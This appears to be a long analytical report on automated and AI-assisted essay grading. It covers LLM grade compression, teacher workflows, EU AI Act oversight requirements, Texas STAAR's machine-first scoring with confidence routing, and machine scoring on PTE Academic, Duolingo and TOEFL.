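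The method probably exaggerates the compression somewhat. Corsi and colleagues chose the instructions that produced the smallest squared errors, which favors marks near the middle. Some assignments with very high or low human marks also presumably got them partly because the marker was unusually generous or harsh. But telling the models to avoid compression didn't make any of them more accurate, and a 12-mark gap is hard to attribute to the method alone.

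When a tool suggests grades, the narrow spread of its marks matters more than their average error. If teachers moved halfway toward marks like these, a 10-mark difference between two students would shrink to about 6. The strongest students would lose marks and the weakest would gain them, yet each final grade would look like a reasonable compromise.

A second AI would not be much of a safeguard. All three models missed the human mark in the same direction on 63 percent of assignments, compared with the 19 percent expected if their errors had been unrelated. Corsi and colleagues conclude that a panel of models can reinforce a shared bias. They may be right, but each assignment had only one agreed human mark, and whenever that mark was wrong, three accurate models would also have appeared to err together. With only one mark per assignment, the study also could not measure how consistent the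 human marking was at each university, and less consistent marking might partly explain Manchester Metropolitan's low agreement.

Newer models have since replaced these three, and fine-tuned models or ones given sample essays may do better. Corsi and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the model changes.

### Designs between the two

Some arrangements keep part of the tool's convenience without showing the teacher a grade at the start.

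In the workflow Jisc calls dual marking, the teacher reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback. The teacher then comments on that feedback, and the AI uses both sets of comments to write a second draft. Jisc reports that this worked well in its pilot but gives no measurements. Notes also protect against the tool's influence less than a grade would. "Good argument, thin evidence" is compatible with a 58 and a 66, so the teacher can still drift toward whichever the tool suggests. Entering and locking a grade first would prevent this and make every essay a fair test of the tool. The teacher still has to read everything, so any time saved is in writing the comments.

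Alternatively, the software can show its grade only when it differs from the teacher's locked grade by more than a set threshold. This resembles the GRE's check score, except that the same teacher resolves the disagreement and knows there is one. Some teachers will adopt the software's grade and others will defend their own. It would be better to send the essay to a colleague who has seen neither grade. The threshold also needs care, because with models like those Corsi and colleagues tested, a threshold of 10 marks would flag a large share of first-class work and encourage teachers to mark it down.

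No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments for schools, avoids grades during the judging altogether. It uses comparative judgment, in which a judge looks at two pieces of writing and picks the better one. An algorithm combines thousands of such decisions into a scale. In the usual model, if pieces A and B have qualities a and b,

probability that a judge prefers A = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b)))

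The algorithm finds the quality values that best fit all the decisions. Two equal pieces each win half the time, and a piece that is 2 units better wins 88 percent of the time.

No More Marking first asked LLMs to mark each piece of writing separately and found that they made baffling errors. It then had them compare pieces in pairs, and it now recommends that AI make 90 percent of the decisions and teachers 10 percent. The company's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports an assessment of about 70,000 pieces by pupils in Years 7 to 9 at 177 UK secondary schools. Teachers made 133,983 decisions, and the AI agreed with 83 percent of them. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon, who help run the company, say that two people agree about 85 percent of the time.

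This agreement rate is more informative than an acceptance rate because the humans and the AI judge separately, but it still depends on how far apart in quality the paired essays are. By the formula above, two judges would agree on half of the pairs of equal quality and on 79 percent of pairs that are 2 units apart, so the human and AI figures are comparable only if they come from similar pairs.

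Christodoulou and Wheadon say that each piece of writing is in at least two of the human comparisons, which should reveal an AI that has gone badly wrong across a whole assessment. Two comparisons are too few to correct an individual pupil's score. The company also reports that every very large disagreement so far was the human's mistake, caused for example by bad handwriting or a wrong click. Its own staff made that judgment. A judgment from an outside panel that did not know which decision was the AI's would be more convincing.

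These tools could save teachers a lot of time. No More Marking estimates that a set of 30 essays takes two hours to mark with a rubric, one hour by human comparison and six minutes with AI judges. But the two-hour figure is an assumption, and the six-minute figure is calculated as a tenth of the one-hour figure.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes in education as high-risk, which means they are allowed but their makers and users must meet extra requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put tools that propose grades in this category if the work counts toward a final evaluation, even if a teacher approves each grade. Tools that only give feedback to support learning fall outside this category.

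The draft would also exempt a tool that looks for anomalies in grades a teacher has already given, provided that a person properly reviews whatever it flags. The exemption covers comparisons with past grading patterns, but the tool must not propose a new assessment. Software that grades each essay itself and sends an alert only when its grade differs from the teacher's therefore seems unlikely to qualify.

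These requirements do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. Under the amended text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, they apply to this class of high-risk systems from December 2, 2027.

From then on, people must be able to oversee such a tool effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the oversight rule, requires the provider to enable them to understand the tool's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the tool. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of "automation bias", which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

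Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. The Greek teachers already distrusted AI grading, yet they corrected a harsh score less when they thought it came from an AI. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A teacher who knows about the bias may still accept the suggested grades when 90 essays are due back in the morning. Hiding the suggestion until the teacher has entered a grade would do more, but Article 14 does not require it.

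## Scoring by machine first, with humans reading a sample

In machine-first scoring, people read only some of the essays, mostly ones that the program's rules pick out as doubtful, whereas a teacher using a grading tool is still supposed to read every essay. The best-documented example is the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). In spring 2024, students gave 9.7 million written answers on the state's reading tests. The scoring engine alone decided the scores of 71.8 percent of them, and people decided the rest.

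### How Texas chooses the essays that people read

There were eight tests, one for each grade from 3 to 8 and for each of the high school courses English I and English II. Each test had one essay and two shorter written questions. Raters score an essay's ideas from 0 to 3 and its conventions, such as grammar and spelling, from 0 to 2. Texas adds two raters' scores, so students receive up to 6 points for ideas and 4 for conventions. The engine predicts these totals.

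The Texas Education Agency describes the procedure in its technical report:

1. The engine gives a zero to any essay that breaks one of several fixed rules, and no person reads it. The rules cover blank pages, refusals such as "I don't know", essays of fewer than nine words, essays mainly in Spanish, essays that repeat the same text over and over, and essays with at least 80 percent of their text copied from the reading passage, the question or the directions.
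2. The program sends about 10 percent of the remaining essays to raters at random.
3. Essays that look unusual to the engine go to expert raters.
4. Essays go to raters if the engine has low confidence in its own score.
5. The engine's score stands for everything else.

The labels the engine attaches in steps 1 and 3 are called condition codes. Two raters read each essay from the random and low-confidence groups without seeing the engine's score, and an expert resolves any difference of more than a point on either part of the rubric. The human score then replaces the engine's.

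| What happened to the essay | Essays | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People read it: random sample | 291,526 | 9.0% |
| People read it: unusual (condition code) | 118,963 | 3.7% |
| People read it: low confidence | 531,613 | 16.5% |
| **All essays that people read** | **942,102** | **29.2%** |
| Automatic zero, no human reader | about 320,000 | 10.0% |
| Engine's score stands, no human reader | about 1,960,000 | 60.8% |
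| **All essays** | **3,222,575** | **100%** |

Two readings of every essay would have taken about 6.4 million readings. Texas needed fewer than 2 million, not counting adjudication.

The random sample is 9.0 percent of all essays, rather than 10, because the program draws it only from essays that did not receive an automatic zero. No rater sees an automatic zero unless someone asks for a rescore, so the program cannot tell how often a rater would have given such an essay some points. Most of the rules are safe enough, since any rater would give a blank page a zero. The copying rule is riskier, because a student could add a few good sentences to a long copied passage and still get a zero. The rules also affect the youngest students most. In third grade, 15.7 percent of essays got an automatic zero, most of them for being too short. Having raters read even 1 percent of the automatic zeros would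 add only about 3,200 essays and would show whether the rules work.

Step 3 covers several kinds of unusual essay. Some use many words that were not in the engine's training essays. Others have odd scores, either because the engine's two internal models disagree by more than a point or because a very short essay earned points. Expert raters gave the essays with unfamiliar words a zero for ideas 97 to 100 percent of the time, so the vocabulary flag evidently finds writing that nobody could score, and the agency is considering no longer sending these essays to people. The essays with odd scores varied much more. In fifth grade, experts gave a third of them a zero for ideas and about 5 percent a 5 or 6, so there is no safe automatic score for this group.

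### How the engine estimates its own confidence

The engine has two models for each part of the rubric, each trained to predict one rater's score. Each model outputs a probability for every possible score. To get the total, the engine multiplies the two models' probabilities for each pair of scores, adds the products for pairs with the same total, and reports the most probable total.

Two invented essays show how this works. To keep the arithmetic short, both models give the same probabilities, and any score other than 1 or 2 has a probability of zero.

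| | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's probability for a score of 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Each model's probability for a score of 2 | 90% | 50% |
| Probability that the total is 2 | 1% | 25% |
| Probability that the total is 3 | 18% | 50% |
| Probability that the total is 4 | 81% | 25% |
| Engine's score | 4 | 3 |

The engine outputs a single number in both cases, but Essay B is on the border between two score points, as low-confidence essays typically are. Its score is little better than a random choice between the two.

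A separate confidence model turns such patterns into an estimate. The contractor, Cambium Assessment, takes essays that raters have scored and that played no part in training the engine, and records a 1 for each essay on which the engine matched the final human score and a 0 for each one on which it did not. It then fits a probit regression:

probability of a match = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's describe the pattern of the models' outputs, the b's are weights, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. Cambium uses one such model for ideas and another for conventions. It puts the two results on a common scale, adds them, and converts the sum to a percentile. Essays below the 10th percentile go to raters.

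A percentile cutoff ranks essays by how doubtful their scores are but sets no minimum standard. If the engine is poor, essays just above the cutoff could also have doubtful scores, and the program would still report them. The confidence model predicts only whether the engine will match the raters, so it cannot flag errors that the engine and the raters share.

The cutoff did not flag exactly 10 percent of essays in practice. Texas used two versions of the engine that spring, and an essay went to raters if either version's confidence was low. If each version had flagged 10 percent, the combined figure would have been between 10 and 20 percent, depending on overlap. In seventh grade it was 24.3 percent, so at least one version flagged more than 10 percent. This was probably because the percentiles came from an earlier set of essays, and that spring's seventh-graders wrote more essays that were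 hard for the engine to score.

### Retraining on the same spring's essays

The first version of the engine was trained on essays from a 2022 field test. It scored essays as they came in during testing, from April 7 to April 19, 2024. A few days after testing closed, Cambium retrained every model on essays from the random sample that raters had already scored, and the new version rescored everything. Essays with a human score kept that score. If the new version raised a new flag on an essay, the essay went to raters.

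The agency says it retrains the engine because students write differently from year to year and the engine should reflect how the current raters apply the rubric. The Texas Tribune accurately reported before the tests that the engine would not learn from one response to the next. Its statement that the engine would always defer to its original programming was misleading, because the retrained models produced the engine's final scores.

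Retraining also makes the engine less independent of that year's raters. If the raters score too severely one spring, a retrained engine will also score too severely, including on the essays nobody reads, and its scores will still agree with the raters'. Comparing the raters' scores with those of the engine from the field test might have revealed the change.

Human scores arrived slowly, so the contractor had only 50,209 essays for retraining, 17 percent of the random sample. For English II it had 2,515, and it held back only 376 of those to test the result. The two raters agreed on most of the essays whose scores arrived in time, so these were probably easier to score than average, and the results on held-out essays may overstate how well the engine scores. The agency wants human scores to arrive sooner. It is also considering using only the retrained version to decide which essays people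 read, which could reduce the number considerably. The retrained models flagged only about 36,000 essays as unusual, so the first version must have flagged most of the 118,963 in that group.

### What the random sample shows

Raters scored all three groups of essays, but only the random sample can show how well the engine scores essays in general. Suppose an engine matches the raters on 60 percent of 800 ordinary essays and 35 percent of 200 difficult ones, so its true agreement rate is 55 percent. The testing program sends raters a random 100 essays and then all the remaining difficult ones, about 180. Pooling all the essays the raters read would give an agreement rate of 42 percent, and counting only the ordinary ones would give 60 percent. The random 100 would give 55 percent on average, because they contain, on average, the same proportion of difficult essays as the full 1,000.

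The figures below are simple averages across the eight tests in Texas. They leave out essays with condition codes.

| | Ideas (0–6), random | Ideas, low confidence | Conventions (0–4), random | Conventions, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 54% | 38% | 58% | 38% |
| More than a point apart | 10% | 18% | 9% | 17% |
| QWK | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

On the random sample, every test met the state's limits for essay totals. QWK ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, above the minimum of 0.70, and the largest SMD was 0.10, below the limit of 0.15. Exact agreement looks low partly because the scales are long. On the original short scales, two raters gave identical scores about 67 percent of the time. One of the engine's two models agreed with a rater more often than a second rater did in all 16 comparisons (eight tests with two parts each). The other model agreed less often than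 a second rater did in seven of them, by up to 4 percentage points.

These results slightly overstate the engine's performance, because Cambium had used about a sixth of the sampled essays in the retraining. They are still better evidence than the held-out results, which come from fewer and easier essays.

The low-confidence results suggest that the confidence model works as intended, flagging essays on which the engine disagrees with human raters. Some of the errors also ran in one direction. On English I conventions, the engine averaged 1.83 points on low-confidence essays and the raters 2.27, an SMD of 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the whole random sample. Without the extra human readings, those students would have lost almost half a point on average.

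Human raters also found the low-confidence essays hard to score. Two raters gave identical scores on only 55 percent of them, compared with 67 percent in the random sample. Part of the fall in QWK occurs because low-confidence essays cluster in the middle of the scale, and the same errors lower QWK more when scores are close together. Still, the raters' disagreement makes a human score on a borderline essay less certain than "the human score stands" might suggest, though two readings and an expert are a better way to settle it than the engine's score.

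Texas did not separately report how accurate the engine was on the 1.96 million essays it scored alone, which is what matters most to students, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. If low-confidence essays make up about a fifth of the random sample, as they do of the other essays, then the engine would have matched the raters' ideas score on about 58 percent of the rest and missed by more than a point on 7 or 8 percent. At that rate, roughly 150,000 students received an ideas score at least two points, out of six, away from what raters would have given. Not all of these differences are engine errors, because a second pair of raters would also have disagreed with the first pair on some of the essays.

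The random sample measures the engine's overall accuracy but lets raters correct very few of its errors. It contained between about 30,000 and 42,000 essays per test, enough to estimate exact agreement to within about 0.6 percentage points. But each error that raters found in it implied about nine similar ones in essays outside it, and the confidence model caught only some of those. Rare problems are also easy to miss. If 40 students in one grade wrote well in a style that the engine scored wrongly, the random sample would include about four of them, among tens of thousands of others.

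This is the main difference from the GRE's check scoring, in which a rater reads every essay. For most Texas essays, the only warning that a score may be wrong comes from the engine.

### Other ways of dividing the work

Massachusetts uses two designs, according to the state education department's guidance, *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. In grades 3 to 8, the engine scores essays first, and raters score 10 percent of them as a quality check, which the state calls a read-behind. A person scores any essay the engine cannot. In grade 10, the engine and a rater each score every essay. People score all the shorter answers on the English tests.

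| Design | Essays with a human reader, per 100,000 | Essays with none |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, grades 3 to 8 | about 10,000 | about 90,000 |
| Texas, spring 2024 | about 29,000 | about 71,000 |
| Massachusetts, grade 10 | 100,000 | 0 |

A 10 percent read-behind can monitor an engine about as well as Texas's random sample, if the program draws it at random. In Texas, humans also read another 20 percent, the essays that the engine is most likely to get wrong, which should protect individual students better than a read-behind alone. The grade 10 design goes further, since every essay has two scores to compare, but it needs at least ten times as many human readings as the lower-grade design.

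England's regulator, Ofqual, took a stricter position. It said in 2024 that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work would not comply with its rules, which require human judgment in marking. Under such a rule, an exam board could use an engine to check its examiners but could not rely on the engine's score alone, which Texas did for about 70 percent of its essays.

### Cost, speed and more writing

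Texas adopted machine-first scoring after it redesigned its tests in 2023. The new tests have six or seven times as many written questions as the old ones, according to the Tribune. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers that year. With the engine, it expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024 and to save $15 million to $20 million a year.

The state still makes this case. In *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026), an agency spokesperson said that scoring by hand would take four to five times as many scorers, cost the same $15 million to $20 million more, and delay results. The first figure is consistent with the Tribune's earlier numbers, which imply more than three times as many. The extra cost is not enormous. It comes to about $5 or $6 for each of the more than 3.2 million students who took the reading tests in spring 2026 (San Angelo LIVE!,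 *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading*, 2026, a reprint of the same article), and part of it would pay for scoring science and social studies answers.

The better argument for the engine is that it lets the state ask students to write more. Jose Rios, the agency's director of student assessment, told the Tribune that the state wanted to keep as many open-ended questions as it could, but that they took an incredible amount of time to score. If the realistic alternative is a multiple-choice test, some error in the essay scores may be acceptable. But whether that is the alternative depends on what the legislature is willing to fund, not on the engine's accuracy.

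### The critics and the rise in zeros

Many educators objected to both the engine and how the state introduced it. The agency had mentioned its interest to lawmakers in 2022 and announced the change at a conference in fall 2023, but some educators told the Tribune that it caught them by surprise. Lori Rapp, superintendent of the Lewisville school district, said districts had not had a detailed enough look at the programming. Texas also uses the scores in grading schools and districts from A to F, and repeated failing grades can lead the state to close a school or replace a district's elected board.

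Kevin Brown, who heads the Texas Association of School Administrators, worried that a computer would not reward originality as human raters had. The agency replied that the system does not penalize unusual answers, because the engine passes slang and unfamiliar language to a person. The 2024 results give this reply little support. Experts gave a zero to almost all the essays flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary, so the flag mainly finds failed attempts. An original essay in ordinary words would not trigger it and would get a human reader only by chance or if the engine's confidence was low. However, the published results do not show that the engine marks original essays down. To find out, the state would need raters to pick out original essays in the random sample, without seeing the engine's scores, and then compare the human and engine scores on those essays.

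The sharpest dispute was about scores of zero. Texas first used the engine in December 2023, on a limited scale. *STAAR Test Scores Are Low as We All Knew They Would Be*, an article by the teachers' union Texas AFT, reports that roughly 8 in 10 English II written responses got a zero in that round. The previous spring, when people did all the scoring, roughly a quarter got a zero.

The agency gave two explanations: most students who test in December are retaking the test after a low score, and the test had been redesigned. In December 2022 a student could get a zero only by not answering, but under the new rubrics an answer without coherent structure or evidence can get one too. This change may well explain an increase since December 2022, but it cannot explain the union's comparison, because the redesigned test was already in use in spring 2023. The difference in students is the remaining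 explanation, but Rapp's district seemed to be a counterexample. Some of its high school students take the test for the first time in December, and it too saw a "drastic increase" in zeros. Rapp could not tell whether the engine or the question caused the increase, and the new rubrics are another possible cause.

The spring 2024 results favor the agency. On all eight tests, people gave zeros for ideas more often than the engine did in the random sample. The gap was largest in fifth grade, where raters gave a zero to 47 percent of essays and the engine to 38 percent. On English II, the engine's zeros and the automatic zeros together made up just under 30 percent of essays, close to the rate a year earlier, when people scored every essay. If the engine had caused the December zeros, it should have produced far more zeros in the spring as well.

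This evidence is indirect, because the December test used a different question and an earlier version of the engine's models. It also leaves the automatic zeros unchecked. The best evidence would come from comparing the zeros that raters and the engine gave to the same random sample of December essays.

Distrust persists. Menchaca reports that schools asked the state to rescore 64,489 reading responses in spring 2026, about three times as many as the year before.

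### The 2025 law

In September 2025 Texas passed a law that replaces STAAR with a new set of tests from the 2027–28 school year. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 8* requires that classroom teachers help set the grading standards for writing and that districts can submit answers for rescoring, but it does not require a person to read every essay. Representative Rafael Anchia raised concerns about AI grading during the debate, but the Washington Examiner's *Texas legislature replaces STAAR Test with three new tests* reports that the new tests would use the same scoring model.

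The law adds a new reason for a second reading. If one more point on the writing portion would lift a student to the next performance level, the state must rescore that portion automatically and at no charge. Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that the agency started early, with the December 2025 tests, and chose to have people do the rescoring.

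Confidence routing sends essays to human readers when the engine is unsure of its score, but it ignores the consequences of an error. A doubtful essay gets a human reader even if no plausible score would change the student's performance level, while an essay that the engine scores confidently may get none even if it decides whether the student passes. It makes sense to also send human readers the essays where a single point could change the result.

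However, rescoring can only raise a student's level. Suppose the engine scores as many students a point too low as a point too high. Rescoring can lift students who are just below a performance level because the engine scored them too low, but students who are just above it because the engine scored them too high keep their level. The share of students reaching each level will therefore tend to rise, even if nobody writes any better. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect students from an undeserved low result, but it will make comparisons with earlier years less reliable.

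The law also weakens the state's speed argument for machine scoring. Students will write their essays between April 1 and April 15 and take the rest of the reading test in May. According to the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the essays come early to leave enough time to score the written answers before results are due, two business days after the May testing period ends. The state could use those roughly six weeks to have people read many more of the essays, if it paid for enough raters.

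## English proficiency tests scored mainly by machine

Engines also do most of the scoring on several tests that people take to prove their English to a university or an immigration authority, including Pearson's PTE Academic, the Duolingo English Test, and ETS's TOEFL. Recently, Pearson has added human scoring to its essays, while ETS appears to have stopped having a person score every TOEFL response.

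### PTE Academic

Only one of the 65 to 75 questions on PTE Academic asks for a full essay, of 200 to 300 words. According to Pearson's *PTE Academic Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*, the essay makes up about 31 percent of the Writing score, which runs from 10 to 90. The rest comes from shorter tasks: one-sentence summaries of written passages (28 percent), sentences typed from dictation (23 percent), and a short summary of a recording (18 percent).

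Under Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide*, an essay can score up to 26 points: 6 each for content, for structure and coherence, and for range of language, and 2 each for form, grammar, vocabulary and spelling. An essay that scores zero for content or form, for instance because it has fewer than 120 words, receives no points for the other criteria either.

Pearson trained its engine, the Intelligent Essay Assessor, on human ratings of responses from a field test with more than 10,000 people. The engine uses latent semantic analysis, a method that learns from large bodies of text which words and passages are similar in meaning, so it can recognize a relevant point in unfamiliar wording. The standard form of this method ignores word order, so Pearson overstates the similarity when it writes that the engine "understands" text much as a human does. The engine's scores do track human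 ones closely, with a correlation of 0.88 for writing that Pearson reports from more than 50,000 responses.

Until 2024, people scored live responses only when the engine could not score them reliably. That year, Pearson began having a person score the content of every response to two speaking tasks (*PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide*, 2024). A person now scores content on seven tasks, including the essay and both kinds of summary, and also reviews the essay's structure and range of language. The expansion seems to date from August 2025, when Pearson changed the scoring model "to better detect copied or unoriginal responses" (Pearson, 2025).

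The main reason was memorized templates, which both the engine and human raters had trouble recognizing. In the Pearson paper *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, Hughes and Clesham (2024) add that the company is more comfortable leaving some decisions to people.

When the engine and the rater give different content scores, a second person decides. The engine's content score is therefore a check score with a discrepancy threshold of zero, which sends many essays to a second person when the scale runs from 0 to 6. If the engine and the rater matched exactly on 60 percent of essays, the other 40 percent would need a second human reading, which is close to the rate ETS predicted for the GRE. The three qualities that people review carry 18 of the essay's 26 points, so the essay no longer fits very well with Pearson's current description of the test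 as "primarily AI scored".

The human scores are not fully independent, at least on the two original speaking tasks. According to Hughes and Clesham, the rater sees a label saying whether the engine found significant, some, or little to no evidence of memorized material. The label helps because no rater can know every template in circulation, but it also gives the rater a clue to the score, since a mostly memorized response can get a zero for content. Pearson tested human review on 998 people, and their speaking scores with and without it correlated at 0.95. But the raters in that trial did not see the labels, so it did not test the procedure Pearson went on to use.

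Human raters also take over completely if a test taker asks for a rescore. Two raters score every open response, and a third settles any differences.

### The Duolingo English Test

The Duolingo test takes about an hour at home and reports scores from 10 to 160 in steps of 5. The company's technical manual, *Duolingo English Test* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025), lists four tasks that count toward Writing: describing a picture, summarizing a conversation, an interactive writing task and a longer writing sample.

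Duolingo scores its test with automated models trained with the help of experts, so the machine score is the only score. The company's standards call for high agreement with human ratings and for training data that represent the test takers. The speaking tasks are meant to show content, coherence, grammar, vocabulary, fluency and pronunciation. The first four are obvious criteria for writing too.

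People review test questions, examine every session for cheating before Duolingo releases the result, and meet weekly to look for anomalies in the scores. When they examine a session, they check whether the test taker followed the rules, not whether the essay deserves its score.

Writing scores on Duolingo's test are very consistent. Among people who took the test twice within a week, the correlation between the two scores was 0.93, after Duolingo weighted the results so that the group resembled first-time test takers. The standard error of measurement, the typical gap between a person's score and the average they would get over many attempts, is about 6 points.

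Agreement with an outside test is much weaker. Duolingo collected the results of 1,943 people who had also taken IELTS, a rival test with longer essays, within 90 days. The two Writing scores correlated at only 0.54. Random error alone is unlikely to explain this, because two tests of exactly the same ability would correlate at √(0.93 × 0.80), or 0.86, if IELTS Writing had a reliability of 0.80 (an assumed figure). Some of the gap may arise because the people sampled had similar levels of English, and some people will have improved between tests. But the two sections probably also measure somewhat different things.

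In Duolingo's own analysis, Naismith and colleagues used PRMSE to compare how well the reported Writing score and the overall score predict a person's true writing score, meaning the average over many such tests. The Writing score had a PRMSE of 0.93 and the overall score had 0.97, so the overall score is the better guide for a university that wants to know how well an applicant would write on the Duolingo test. Naismith and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the Writing score and explain that Duolingo reports the separate scores because users want them and governments require them.

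### The TOEFL since January 2026

The TOEFL that ETS introduced on January 21, 2026 gives test takers up to 23 minutes for writing. They put the words of ten sentences in order, write an email, and write a post for an online class discussion. Each sentence is scored right or wrong, and together they supply half of the section's 20 raw points. ETS dropped the older task of writing one response about both a reading passage and a lecture.

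Manna and colleagues list examples of what the engine measures in the email and the post. The content measures include the number of sentences, coherence and similarity to the question. The politeness measures, for the email, include the use of words such as "could" and "perhaps". All of these are proxes in Page's sense.

To test the engine, ETS had two people score 1,914 responses. The two human scores correlated at 0.85 with each other, and the engine's scores correlated at 0.86 with their average. An average of two ratings is easier to match than a single rating. If raters' errors are random, the engine would correlate at about 0.83 with a single rater, which is still a good result but slightly below the 0.85 between the two human raters.

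ETS has not published how many responses people now read. ETS's *Using AI for faster and better scoring* (2024) describes a process in which both AI and a person evaluate every response, and a second person reviews any disagreement. For the new test, ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (2025) states that the engine will score writing and speaking, while human ratings train it and "provide oversight". According to Manna and colleagues, people score responses that are difficult for the engine or that it scores with low confidence, and they regularly review a random sample.

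This is much like the Texas design, but Manna and colleagues, unlike Texas, don't give the size of the random sample or the confidence level at which a response goes to a person. They also write that more than one rater scores each test taker's responses. If they mean human raters, this is hard to reconcile with the rest of their account. The sentence may be left over from a description of the old procedure.

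Accounts from outside ETS differ on how much of the scoring people do. Gün Alayafı, Ertuğan and Demirdirek report in *2026 TOEFL iBT*, an article for Sabancı University in Turkey, that ETS representatives told them in November 2025 that not every response would necessarily get human review. The test-preparation site TOEFL Resources first suggested, in *2026 TOEFL Format Revealed*, that AI might do all the scoring. After reading the technical manual, TOEFL Resources (2025) concluded that people would score some responses. The later account fits ETS's documents better, but "some" could mean 2 percent or 40 percent, and the protection that human scoring offers depends heavily on that share.

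### What stands in for a second reader

The GRE protects test takers from a badly scored essay by getting another score for the same essay. The English tests rely more on many pieces of evidence, so one bad score matters less. A badly scored essay affects about a third of the Writing score and 7 percent of the Overall score on PTE Academic, but it affects the whole writing score on the GRE, which now has one essay.

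Using more tasks also makes scores depend less on the choice of prompt, which a second reader cannot do. A test taker may do badly on one prompt because they have nothing to say about it, and two excellent raters would both give that essay a low score. With several tasks, good luck on one tends to offset bad luck on another.

But if the engine consistently misjudges a person's way of writing, it will do so on every task. Suppose that the engine undervalues short, plain sentences. Someone who writes that way loses points on the email, the discussion post and the summary alike, and averaging the three scores does nothing to restore them. If *k* is the number of tasks, then

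error variance of the average = engine bias² + (topic luck² + one-off scoring errors²)/k

where each term on the right is a standard deviation. The table uses invented values of 0.3 points for the engine's bias toward or against a person's style, 0.5 for topic luck and 0.4 for one-off scoring errors. It assumes that a human rater makes one-off errors of the same size but does not share the engine's bias.

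| Design | Typical error | Share of error variance due to engine bias |
|---|---|---|
| One essay, engine only | 0.71 | 18% |
| One essay, average of engine and rater | 0.59 | 6% |
| Four tasks, engine only | 0.44 | 47% |
| Twelve tasks, engine only | 0.35 | 72% |
| Four tasks, average of engine and rater | 0.32 | 21% |

Four tasks with no human reader give a more accurate score than one essay with two readers, so the English tests have a good argument for their design. However, most of the error that remains after many tasks is the engine's own bias, and adding still more tasks cannot reduce the typical error below 0.30. A human rater on each of the four tasks does more good than eight extra tasks. (The advantage would be smaller if raters shared the engine's bias.)

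Published reliability figures do not reveal this kind of error. ETS estimated a reliability of 0.87 for TOEFL Writing from how consistently people performed across its parts, and Duolingo compared two attempts by the same person. Both methods treat an engine that scores the same person too low every time as consistent. In the four-task example, if test takers' true levels have a standard deviation of 1 point, either method would give a reliability of about 0.91. The actual reliability would be 0.84, measured as the share of variation in scores that reflects true differences in writing.

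Pooling evidence across sections does more to limit the effect of bias in the writing engine, because reading questions have fixed answers and a separate engine scores speaking. On PTE Academic, such a bias can affect the three composed tasks, which make up 77 percent of the Writing score but only 18 percent of the Overall score. However, the pooled evidence may not reflect writing ability. Someone with good listening and spelling skills can do well on dictation without being able to organize an argument.

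The third substitute is statistical monitoring. Duolingo tracks average scores, the mix of test takers, the results of people who repeat the test, and the difficulty of each question. This can reveal a sudden change, such as a faulty update that lowers everyone's scores. It is much less likely to reveal a bias present from the start, because the biased scores are part of the normal pattern. Finding such a bias requires blind human scoring of a random sample.

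### The providers and their critics

The providers' case rests largely on speed, cost and access. ETS promises TOEFL scores within 72 hours. Duolingo charges a fraction of the price of other tests, and Naismith and colleagues point out that some of its test takers live more than 1,000 kilometers from the nearest center approved for UK visa tests. For these people, a slightly less accurate test may be much better than one they cannot reach. Hughes and Clesham also argue that technology makes scoring faster, with far less error and unintended bias than human judgment.

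Duolingo supports its case with students' grades. At four US universities, average grades for students admitted with Duolingo scores ranged from 3.48 to 3.72, compared with 3.47 to 3.75 for IELTS and 3.50 to 3.78 for TOEFL. Naismith and colleagues conclude that the tests predict academic success equally well. But the averages could be this similar even if the scores predicted nothing, as long as the universities chose equally strong students on other grounds, such as school grades. The result is reassuring for a university that already accepts the test, but it is weak evidence about the scoring of writing.

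The most detailed criticism of the new TOEFL comes from a report published by its competitor IELTS, *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS* (Ren and Blackhurst, 2026). Ren and Blackhurst object that the short tasks leave little room for planning and revising, and that the test no longer requires writing from sources, which students will have to do at university. They also argue that a test taker could raise some of the engine's content measures by writing more sentences, even loosely related ones, or by adding stock linking phrases.

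IELTS would benefit if universities lost confidence in the TOEFL, but ETS's own description of the test supports the first two objections. The objection to the engine is less certain. ETS gives only examples of the engine's features and does not publish their weights, so Ren and Blackhurst cannot show that padding an answer would raise its score. ETS could settle the question by adding irrelevant sentences to real responses and publishing the effect on their scores.

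ETS, whose TOEFL competes with Duolingo's test, has published similar criticism. In the ETS research report *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, Cushing (2025) argues that Duolingo's commitment to automated scoring and question writing limits how fully its test can represent academic English. Cushing considered the TOEFL more academic partly because it had long passages and asked test takers to combine information from several texts in their writing. The 2026 revision of the TOEFL shortened the passages and removed that writing task, so the argument now counts against the TOEFL as well.

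Gün Alayafı and colleagues, who do not sell a competing test, worry about transparency and fairness when a person does not read every response, and about whether a shorter test can measure each skill reliably. They offer no data. ETS could address part of their concern by publishing the share of responses that people read and how often those readers changed the engine's score.

### Acceptance by universities and governments

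Many universities accept machine-scored tests. Naismith and colleagues count more than 5,900 academic programs in over 100 countries that accept Duolingo scores. Each institution sets its own minimum score. Pearson gives typical PTE Academic minimums of 51 to 60 for undergraduate degrees and 57 to 67 for postgraduate degrees.

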